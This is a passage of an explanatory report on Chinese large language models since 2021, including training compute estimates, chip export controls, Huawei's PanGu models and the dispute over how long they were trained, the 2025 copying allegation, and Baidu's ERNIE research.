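# Chinese large language models since 2021 and the capability gap with the United States

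## What it takes to train a large language model, and why the early Chinese ones matter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes, for any passage of text, how likely each possible next word is. It can answer questions, translate or write computer code by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the passage. In May 2020, the US company OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was ten times the size of any earlier model of the same general design. Three Chinese companies announced larger models between April and December 2021: Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones; Inspur, which makes servers; and Baidu, which runs a search engine.

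Some observers take these announcements as a sign that AI capabilities spread quickly from the United States to China. Others think the early Chinese models were weaker than their size suggested. The dispute matters in practice because how quickly a Chinese lab can match a US advance determines how long the US lead lasts.

### Text, chips and people

An LLM consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers by which the program multiplies its input at each step. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This phase, called pretraining, covered 300 billion tokens for GPT-3.

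*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, down to 570 gigabytes. The team trained a separate program to tell raw web pages from reference-quality writing, used it to discard most of the poor pages, removed near-duplicates, and added books and Wikipedia. They trained the model on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. A model of this size does not fit into the memory of one chip, so the engineers split both the individual layers and the sequence of layers across many chips, which had to exchange results throughout the run.

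The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. Six tuned the computing clusters, one wrote fast low-level code for the chips, and others built the training software, filtered the data or designed the tests. In a discussion of GPT-3 reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant compared this kind of work to particle accelerator experiments, which also need many people with different backgrounds. Mistakes at this scale are expensive to fix. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left material from some of their test sets in the training text, but they could not afford to repeat the training run.

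After pretraining alone, a model can continue any text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Developers now add a later phase, post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers and ratings of its own attempts, and also learns to reason at length. OpenAI tested its 2020 model GPT-3 without post-training. It used few-shot evaluation, in which the tester puts some examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and the model has to complete one more. Pretraining runs from 2020 and 2021, whether Chinese or American, are therefore not evidence of skill at post-training.

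### The compute rule

The usual measure of the effort behind a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple approximation for it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller terms. The largest is the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, and which Brown and colleagues put at usually under 10% of the total.

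For GPT-3 the rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Papers of the period often use a larger unit, the petaFLOP/s-day. This is the work that a machine performing 10^15 operations per second does in one day, or 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The run's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP is therefore about 3,646 petaFLOP/s-days. Brown and colleagues report 3,640 because they start from a slightly lower parameter count of 174.6 billion. The run would have taken one such machine about ten years, or a thousand of them a little under four days.

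### Why a parameter count misleads

Parameter counts dominated the announcements of 2021. Ding and Xiao (2023) argue in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a survey of 26 Chinese models, that size can serve as a rough proxy for performance because performance improves predictably with scale. But the parameter count is only one of the two factors in the compute rule. The table below applies the rule to five models from US companies and from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab. The sizes and token counts come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

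| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
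| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 20 |

Chinchilla was trained with nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3, though it has well under half as many parameters. LaMDA used less than half of GPT-3's compute, with almost four-fifths as many parameters. The rule is approximate. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 14% above the figure in the table.

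All five are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its parameter count can mislead by a much larger factor. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes a simple version from Google. Certain layers of the model contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts". For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert and sends the token only to the one with the highest score. Adding experts adds parameters while the number of operations per token stays about the same, and the Google team reached more than a trillion parameters this way. For such a model, the compute rule has to use the active parameters, those that process a given token. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 10 billion of them active, would have almost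 six times as many parameters as GPT-3. Training it on 300 billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of GPT-3's training compute.

MoE models are a real technical advance. Fedus and colleagues matched a dense model's quality up to seven times faster on the same hardware, after overcoming unstable training. Still, training a trillion-parameter MoE model is quite a different achievement from training a dense model of the same size, and the largest parameter counts reported for Chinese models, up to 14.5 trillion in Ding and Xiao's survey, belong to MoE models.

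### What Chinchilla changed

The race for size had a theoretical basis. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice in March 2022 by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text.

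One of their methods is easy to follow. They fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes within it. Since the budget is fixed, a larger model gets fewer tokens. Plotting the final prediction error (the "loss") against model size gave a valley, and the bottom of the valley was the best size for that budget. They repeated this for nine budgets and watched how the best size moved. In another method they fitted a formula to all their results:

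loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss from the part of language that no model can predict. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Once a model is large, adding parameters barely reduces the second term and does not reduce the third.

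Each method showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about three times as much of each. The earlier result differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same number of tokens and the same training schedule for all their models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to another difference: the earlier study did not count the parameters that encode the vocabulary.

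DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one pair of large runs, but Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task they tried. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers now often go far beyond 20 on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run.

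By this standard GPT-3 was badly undertrained. Hoffmann and colleagues would have trained a model of its size on around 4 trillion tokens (3.7 trillion in their table, 4.2 trillion in their text), but it was trained on 0.3 trillion. So a low ratio of tokens to parameters does not by itself set a Chinese model of 2021 apart from its US contemporaries. It is fairer to compare the Chinese models' training data with what GPT-3 actually received.

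### US controls on chips

Compute requires chips, and nearly all the developers in Ding and Xiao's survey wanted the same ones. Only 3 of the 26 models explicitly did without Nvidia hardware. The models of 2021 all came before the US government restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these export controls and has revised them several times. The main dates for present purposes are:

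- October 2022: the US introduces controls on the export of advanced chips to China.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a framework for chip exports to the whole world.
- May 2025: BIS, under a new administration, announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access to chips takes effect. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

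The latest rule addresses a gap in the earlier ones, which stopped chips from going to China or to Chinese companies but still let those companies rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch puts this limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip can perform roughly one petaFLOP per second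 in the number format common in training, so 750 of them at full speed would finish GPT-3's training calculation in about five days. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with certain exceptions for US companies.

### The argument for fast diffusion, and the reply

The argument that capabilities spread fast between the two countries runs in four steps.

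1. Chinese organisations trained very large models early. Huawei's PanGu-α (207 billion parameters) appeared 11 months after GPT-3, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 (245 billion) after more than 16, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan (260 billion) after almost 19. For Yuan 1.0 and Titan, Ding and Xiao cite 4,095 and about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, which puts both at or above GPT-3's level for practical purposes.
2. They therefore have experience comparable to that of US labs. Anyone who completes a run of this size has had to clean terabytes of text, spread one model over hundreds or thousands of chips and keep the whole thing from failing for weeks.
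3. Many researchers in US labs received their training in China. They often share teachers, a language and personal contacts with the staff of Chinese labs, and some of them go back.
4. If the experience is similar and the researchers come from the same pool, little is left that could confine an advance to one country. Capabilities spread fast.

Those who disagree argue that the announcements of 2021 are evidence that Chinese organisations could build very large models, but much weaker evidence that they could train them well. Huawei's team stopped training its largest PanGu-α model after 40 billion tokens. By Ding and Xiao's account, the run used 796 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, less than a quarter of GPT-3's total. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, cut the training of its PLUG model from a planned 120 days to 35. The models with a trillion or more parameters were mixture-of-experts (MoE)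 models, trained with far less compute than the headlines implied.

Much of what a lab learns from a large training run is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and find hard to write down. They learn, for example, which warning signs to take seriously and which shortcuts ruin a run three weeks later. This knowledge stays with the team that did the work. A graduate of a Chinese university who joins OpenAI adds to OpenAI's experience and would bring that experience to China only by moving there.

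Finally, compute is the deciding factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute lowered the prediction error by only about 11%, so a lab that wants to keep up has to keep multiplying its resources. Learning how to train models well also takes compute. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. If the US and its allies hold most of the advanced chips, a Chinese lab can fall behind even after reading every published paper.

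### What evidence would bear on the premises

To show that the early Chinese runs were comparable to GPT-3, we need to know the kind of model, the number of training tokens and the compute used in each case, and whether the developers finished the run as planned, not just release dates and parameter counts. Test results matter too, preferably from outsiders and under the same few-shot conditions that OpenAI used.

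Experience is harder to observe. Relevant evidence includes a lab's record of large training runs after its first, and whether the same people stayed to do them. Technical reports that describe failures and how they were fixed are also relevant, because they are difficult to write without first-hand experience. Reaching a given score with less compute than competitors needed would also suggest skill, provided the lab did not get that skill from others.

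Testing the premise about researchers starts with counting the people in US labs who took their first degree in China. That count alone could support either side, so the direction and timing of their moves matter more. A large group that stays in the US for good is a loss to Chinese labs, whereas a steady flow of people returning after some years at a leading US lab would bring those labs tacit knowledge.

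If compute decides how capable models are, Chinese models should have fallen further behind after October 2022, with some delay while stocks of older chips lasted. If they kept pace on much less compute, that would be evidence against the claim. Rented and smuggled chips complicate the test because they make it hard to know how much compute a Chinese lab really had.

The delay between the first US model to reach a certain level and the first Chinese model to do so measures how fast capabilities spread. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can pass on an ability without the experience that produced it. A Chinese model that caught up this way would be evidence that the capability had spread quickly, but it would not show whether its developer could have reached the same level alone.

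## Huawei: PanGu and training on Chinese-designed chips

PanGu-α, announced on 26 April 2021, was the first Chinese language model with more parameters than GPT-3. It is a dense model with 207 billion parameters, trained on Huawei's Chinese-designed Ascend 910 chips. On paper, this makes it one of the most impressive Chinese models of 2021, but its significance depends on how long the team trained it, and the published figures for this contradict each other.

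### The team and the text

Several organisations built PanGu-α, though it is usually considered Huawei's model. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges two Huawei units, as well as Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-sponsored institute in Shenzhen. Ding and Xiao also list Recurrent AI, a start-up whose co-founder Yang Zhilin later founded Moonshot AI. Peng Cheng led the team, according to the model card in MindFormers' *PanguAlpha*. The laboratory also had the computer, a cluster with 4,096 Ascend 910 chips described in *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020). PanGu-α ran on half of these chips. Each can perform 256 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, twice as many as the Nvidia V100 that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

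The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text, much of it web pages from Common Crawl. They removed very short pages, pages that were less than 60% Chinese, and documents containing more than three words from a list of 724 sensitive terms. They then used one classifier to detect spam and another to score quality, following OpenAI's method for GPT-3. After finally removing near-duplicates, they had 1.1 terabytes left, about two-thirds web pages and a quarter e-books.

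The team tested how strict the filters should be by training a small 350-million-parameter model on samples of the cleaned text, and preferred the settings that gave the best predictions on a separate set of good writing. A lab gains this kind of practical knowledge from a large project even if the final model disappoints.

### Splitting one model over 2,048 chips

The largest PanGu-α model takes around 750 gigabytes to store, but an Ascend 910 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, and training needs several times more memory than storage does. The team combined five techniques to fit the model onto the cluster and keep the chips busy.

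1. Data parallelism uses several copies of the model. Each copy processes a different part of the batch, which is the set of text passages for one training step. The copies then pool their results and all make the same change to their parameters.
2. Op-level model parallelism divides individual layers. A layer mostly multiplies its input by large tables of parameters, so each chip can hold a slice of a table, do its share of the multiplication and exchange results with its neighbours.
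3. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line. The batch has to be cut into many small portions. Otherwise most stations stand idle while they wait for the others to pass on their results.
4. Optimizer parallelism deals with bookkeeping. The training algorithm keeps running averages for every parameter, and under plain data parallelism every copy of the model stores the same averages. Here each copy stores and updates only a part of them.
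5. Rematerialisation throws away intermediate results to free memory and computes them again later, when the chips work out how each parameter should change. This costs extra operations.

For the 207-billion-parameter version, the engineers grouped the 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages and cut each layer into 8 slices. One copy of the model took up 16 × 8 = 128 chips, and 16 copies filled 2,048. Chips in the same server have the fastest connections, so the engineers used them for the slices of a layer, which constantly exchange data. Servers in the same rack passed results along the pipeline. Only the pooling between copies had to cross between racks, and it could run in the background.

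Most of these techniques came from published work that Zeng and colleagues cite, much of it by Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The team's own contribution was to get all five working together on Huawei's chips, in Huawei's training software MindSpore. PanGu-α is therefore good evidence that published methods spread quickly, and it shows that the team could do the difficult engineering needed to use them on unfamiliar hardware. In VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese language equivalent of GPT-3*, Maria Antoniak, a researcher at Cornell University, called training such a model "always an engineering feat" but found the Chinese dataset more interesting than the model's design.

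### What the team measured

Zeng and colleagues trained three versions and measured each one's perplexity on held-out web pages. Perplexity is the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Version | Validation perplexity | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion parameters | 19.33 | 2.64 |
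| 13.1 billion parameters | 17.69 | 2.58 |
| 207 billion parameters | 15.59 | 2.49 |

The largest version has 16 times as many parameters as the middle-sized one, but its perplexity is only 12% lower. Because the loss was still falling when training stopped, the team concluded that their models were "under-trained".

Huawei tested the two smaller versions of PanGu on a range of Chinese tasks. Given a few examples in the prompt, the 2.6-billion-parameter version beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 14 of 16 tasks. The 13-billion-parameter version scored about three points higher on average than the smaller one. It answered 31% of factual questions exactly right from memory, against 24% for the smaller version, but was no better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

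Zeng and colleagues reported no such scores for the 207-billion-parameter version and did not explain why. They instead showed samples of its poems, summaries, dialogues and fiction, and reported that people found roughly 90% of its output in these genres acceptable. They acknowledged that its long answers to questions contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical passages. These samples are not enough to compare the model with GPT-3, which OpenAI tested at full size on dozens of tasks.

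### How long the largest model was trained

Ding and Xiao write that the team stopped training at 40 billion tokens, after 796 petaFLOP/s-days, which would explain the weak result. But Zeng and colleagues do not give a total token count in their text. VentureBeat reported 40 billion in the week of the release without naming a source. The same article overstates GPT-3's training total, giving 499 billion tokens, the size of the collection OpenAI drew from, instead of the 300 billion used in training.

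The figure of 796 petaFLOP/s-days also dates from 2021. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives 796.3 for PanGu-α in a comparison with Inspur's own model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues seem to have calculated it from a token count. Their figure for Yuan 1.0, 4,095, matches exactly what one gets by multiplying its parameters and tokens by eight instead of six, which allows for the extra work of rematerialisation. The same formula, applied in reverse to PanGu-α, gives about 42 billion tokens, so the compute figure probably rests on the token count and does not confirm it independently. Ding and Xiao's own table has a different value, 5.83 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 675 petaFLOP/s-days.

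The settings that Zeng and colleagues list for the run point to a much larger total. The largest model trained for 130,000 steps with a setting of 2,048, and then for another 130,000 steps with a setting of 1,024. Each passage was 1,024 tokens long. If the settings are batch sizes, that is, passages per step, the total is

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens.

The team also used these numbers of chips, starting with 2,048 and moving to 1,024 partway through to free the rest for other experiments. If the settings are chip counts, the batch size is unknown and the calculation fails. The numbers for the smaller models, 512 and 1,024, could be either. Zeng and colleagues write that the largest model's batch size was "not comparable" to the others, which would be odd if the batch sizes were 512, 1,024 and 2,048.

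A third estimate, 318 billion tokens, comes from the paper's table of five training sources, which lists each source's size and how many times the run went through it. For instance, the run covered 176.2 billion tokens of web pages 0.85 times, which comes to about 150 billion. But the table also gives each source's share of the training mix, and these shares do not match the number of passes. The public datasets have a listed share of 10%, but their size and number of passes imply 30%.

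The compute rule turns these totals into the following amounts of work.

| Estimate | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | PetaFLOP/s-days | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Xiao, VentureBeat | 40 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 575 | 0.16 |
| Passes through each source | 318 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4,565 | 1.25 |
| Settings read as batch sizes | 409 billion | 5.1 × 10^23 | 5,880 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3,646 | 1 |

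PanGu-α therefore used either about a sixth of GPT-3's compute or distinctly more than GPT-3.

The chips could have processed either 40 billion or 409 billion tokens in the time available. At full speed, 2,048 chips perform 524 petaFLOP/s-days of work per day, but real runs reach only a fraction of that. At 30% of full speed, which Huawei reported for a run in 2025, training on 40 billion tokens would take four or five days. Training on 409 billion would take about 50 days, half of them on the smaller number of chips. The training text includes web pages from December 2020, so the team had at most about 115 days before the announcement, which is enough for 409 billion tokens if the chips ran at 13% of full speed or better.

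The pipeline design suggests that the longer run is more likely. Spreading 40 billion tokens over 260,000 steps gives an average batch of about 150 passages, or roughly ten for each copy of the model. Under a formula in the Yuan 1.0 paper, a 16-stage pipeline that splits its batch into ten portions spends 1.5 times as long waiting as working. Engineers who had planned the layout so carefully are unlikely to have chosen such a small batch unless something else forced them to.

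The results favour the shorter one. If the settings are batch sizes, the largest model received 73 times as much compute as the 13-billion version. Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so the loss should then have dropped by around 19%. The validation loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, fell by only 4%, even though the largest model had an advantage on this test because web pages made up 63% of its training mix and only 10% of the smaller models' mix. The prediction is rough, because Kaplan and colleagues studied English text and well-tuned runs, but the discrepancy is large.

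The team's later work does not settle the matter. The abstract of *Pengcheng-PanGu* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) says the software could spread training over 4,096 processors, but gives no token count. It also calls the 200-billion-parameter model fully open source, but the download list in Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* has files for the 13-billion version and a blank entry for the largest. The laboratory later trained a successor of almost the same size on 1.5 trillion tokens, which suggests that it did not consider the first run sufficient.

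The published figures do not settle how many tokens PanGu-α was trained on. About 40 billion seems somewhat more likely, because the gain in perplexity was poor and the disputed settings match the chip counts, but the list of passes through the text is hard to reconcile with that figure. Neither answer supports the claim that PanGu-α matched GPT-3. Either the team built a system for training a GPT-3-sized model and did only a fraction of the training, or they used more compute than OpenAI with surprisingly poor results. VentureBeat mentions an estimate by researchers from OpenAI and Stanford University that developers of such models might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their work. PanGu-α appeared 11 months after GPT-3 and reproduced its size, but there is no good evidence that it reproduced its abilities.

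### PanGu-Σ: a trillion parameters on 512 chips

*PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Huawei's next large language model, an MoE model with 1.085 trillion parameters. Huawei trained it on 329 billion tokens in about 100 days, using only 512 Ascend 910 chips.

Huawei's team initialized PanGu-Σ from the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α rather than from random numbers. In the top 8 of its 40 layers, the team replaced one block of parameters with 640 experts, each starting as a copy of the block in the older model. The experts belong to 40 groups, one for each subject area or language, such as Chinese, English or program code. PanGu-Σ uses a fixed random table instead of a trained router to assign every token in the vocabulary to one expert within the right group. This avoids overloading some experts while others go unused. It also lets a customer extract the part of the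 model for one area and run it alone.

Each token passes through one expert per layer, so only about 13 billion parameters are active. The compute rule gives 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.29 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of GPT-3's training compute. Huawei published this work in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

The chips also ran far below their theoretical speed. Ren and colleagues estimate that a model of this size would normally need more than 1,000 chips just to provide enough memory. They instead kept part of the data in the host computers' ordinary memory, which is slow to reach. Since each step used only about a tenth of the experts, they moved and updated only those, which made training 6.3 times faster. Even so, the cluster processed 69,905 tokens per second, which works out at about 4% of the chips' theoretical speed. At that rate, 329 billion tokens take 54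 days. Ren and colleagues do not account for the other 46 or so days, although they describe failures and restarts as a serious concern and mention that one saved copy of the full training state took 10 terabytes.

On 16 Chinese test sets, without examples in the prompt, PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6 points, compared with 60.7 for Baidu's 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan and 48.6 for the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α. This is a respectable result because PanGu-Σ used roughly a twelfth of Titan's reported compute, though Huawei's own team ran the comparison, and did so more than a year after Titan's release. The comparison omits the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α, which suggests that Huawei did not consider it its best earlier model.

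### Sanctions and the supply of Ascend chips

The US sanctioned Huawei well before the general export controls of October 2022. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it US technology. A year later, the department extended the restriction to Huawei-designed chips made abroad with US equipment.

This cut off Huawei's source of the Ascend 910. Huawei had designed the chip, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it, using what the chip-analysis firm TechInsights identifies as TSMC's 7-nanometre technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, so by the time PanGu-α was ready, Huawei could no longer order more of the chips that had trained it. The sanctions may not explain why PanGu-Σ was trained on only 512 Ascend 910s, because Ren and colleagues present the small cluster as a design goal.

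Huawei needed a chip that a Chinese factory could produce, and in 2022 SMIC in Shanghai made the Ascend 910B. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared it with the earlier Ascend 910 and found that it had improved less than Huawei advertised. Only three-quarters of the increase in theoretical performance came from improvements in the hardware. The 910B also has fewer working cores than the 910. CSET thinks this is because SMIC's process left too many chips with defects or because SMIC lacked capacity.

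In 2024, it emerged that some Ascend 910B processors contained chips made by TSMC rather than SMIC. These chips had apparently reached Huawei through an intermediary. The number of Ascend processors in use is therefore not a reliable guide to how many China can make.

Developers can compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but this uses more electricity and requires more time for communication between chips. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a "supernode" in which many chips work together as one machine. Almost every major Chinese computer maker at the conference had a supernode product, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The exhibit did not establish how many of these machines Huawei can deliver, which is the number that matters for training.

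### Pangu Ultra and the return to large runs

By 2025, there was little doubt left that Ascend chips could support a large training run. Huawei says it trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. In *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, the research group Epoch AI uses Huawei's figures for size and data to estimate the model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 35 times GPT-3's. Pangu Ultra is smaller than PanGu-α but was trained on almost 100 tokens per parameter, compared with at most two for PanGu-α.

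Pangu Ultra MoE followed in May 2025, with 718 billion parameters. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that useful computation took up 30.0% of the chips' theoretical capacity during training. For PanGu-Σ the figure was about 4%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the PanGu-Σ team had deliberately chosen a model too large for its cluster, but the engineers had clearly learned a lot in between. They still recomputed intermediate results to save memory, but only for selected operations, and they still moved data to the host computers, but fetched it back before the chips needed it. They also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to even out the load.

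By Huawei's own account, the model performs on a par with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. The utilisation figure is also Huawei's, but it comes with a detailed account of how the team achieved it, which is harder to produce without having done the work.

### The copying dispute of 2025

At the end of June 2025, Huawei publicly released the weights of a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE. It has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's later open-weight models are called openPangu.

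Within days, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of parameter values in each layer's attention component and compared how that spread varied across layers in the two models. It found a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's model, turning a dense model into an MoE model by copying its blocks into many experts and training further. Huawei had used the same method for PanGu-Σ, but it started from its own model and described the procedure openly.

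Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops the Pangu models, denied the claim. It said it had not made Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, and that it had respected the licences of the open-source code it used. Soon afterwards, someone claiming to work on the Pangu team posted an anonymous letter on GitHub, alleging that colleagues under pressure to catch up had passed off outside models, including Qwen, as Huawei's own.

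None of this is proven. The letter is an unverified personal account. The correlation is suggestive, but models with similar designs and training methods can develop similar patterns, so it means little unless we know how high the correlation usually is between models known to be unrelated. Huawei's denial is not evidence either. Training logs and saved copies of the model from the first days of the run could settle the question, because at that stage a model that started from random numbers looks very different from one that started as a copy.

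If the accusation is true, Pangu Pro MoE is weaker evidence that Huawei can train a good model from scratch, although Huawei would still have needed working hardware and software to continue training a copied model on thousands of Ascend chips. It would also be an example of abilities spreading from one Chinese company to another, so it would provide little direct evidence of how fast they spread from the United States to China.

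## Baidu: from ERNIE to Ernie Bot

Baidu was working on large neural networks long before GPT-3, partly in the United States. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford researcher who had worked at Google, as its chief scientist, according to *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014). MIT Technology Review reported that his organisation included a new lab in Silicon Valley and two in Beijing. By early 2017 Baidu's AI team had grown to 1,300 people, according to The Edge Malaysia.

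### The Silicon Valley lab

The California lab borrowed its methods from supercomputing. According to The Next Platform, the lab's first employee after Ng and the research lead Adam Coates was Bryan Catanzaro, who came from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes the lab's best-known product, a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin that replaced a chain of hand-built components with neural networks. The team also made training seven times faster than on its previous system, so experiments took days instead of weeks and the team could try many more designs.

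Dario Amodei, now head of the US company Anthropic, joined the lab in late 2014. He is listed first on the Deep Speech 2 paper because the names are in alphabetical order. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled asking, as a newcomer, what would happen if the speech network had more layers and more data. The models kept improving. He says he did not measure this precisely and thought it might be a quirk of speech recognition until he saw the results of OpenAI's first GPT model. He told a16z that after Baidu he spent a year at Google Brain and then about five years at OpenAI, where he co-wrote Kaplan and colleagues' paper on scaling laws.

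After Amodei had left, others at Baidu made the measurements. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took good existing models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into pieces, each about twice as large as the last, looked for the best model size for each piece, and plotted the error against the amount of data. The whole study took roughly 50 years of computing time on a single graphics chip. In every field the error followed a power law:

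error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. The team found β values between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. For translation, β was about −0.128. At that rate, halving the error takes about 225 times as much data, compared with four times as much if β were −0.5. Better model designs reduced the error but did not make it fall faster as data increased.

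The Baidu study appeared more than two years before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws for language models. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier work on scaling with data. The study covered smaller models of an older type and did not lead the company to train anything like GPT-3, but it had already provided the basic reason for doing so by showing that a developer could predict how much a model would improve with more data.

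Several people who had learned this at Baidu took it to US companies. Ng left in 2017. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's method for dividing the layers of a model between chips, had six authors, at least four of whom had worked on one of these two Baidu papers. Baidu's engineers in China later drew on the published work, citing Megatron-LM among the methods behind their largest model of 2021.

### ERNIE 3.0 and the knowledge graph

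ERNIE is Baidu's family of language models, started in 2019. In July 2021, *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented a version with 10 billion parameters. Baidu trained it on 375 billion tokens with 384 Nvidia V100 chips. The compute rule gives 6 × 10^10 × (3.75 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fourteenth of GPT-3's total. At 37.5 tokens per parameter, ERNIE 3.0 was trained on far more text for its size than GPT-3 or PanGu-α.

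ERNIE 3.0 has a large shared network of 48 layers with two small networks on top. One writes text from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it, which is all GPT-3 does. The other is for understanding tasks and can use the words on both sides of a gap. It is trained to fill in hidden names and phrases, put shuffled parts of a paragraph back in order, and identify whether two sentences are neighbours.

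Baidu also trained the model on a knowledge graph, a database of more than 50 million facts. Each fact has three parts, for example "Paris – capital of – France". The team matched facts with text as follows:

1. They took an encyclopedia article and looked up the facts that mention its title.
2. They kept a fact only if both of its entities, here Paris and France, appear in the same sentence of the article.
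3. They gave the model the fact and the sentence together, and hid either the relation ("capital of") or some of the words in the sentence.

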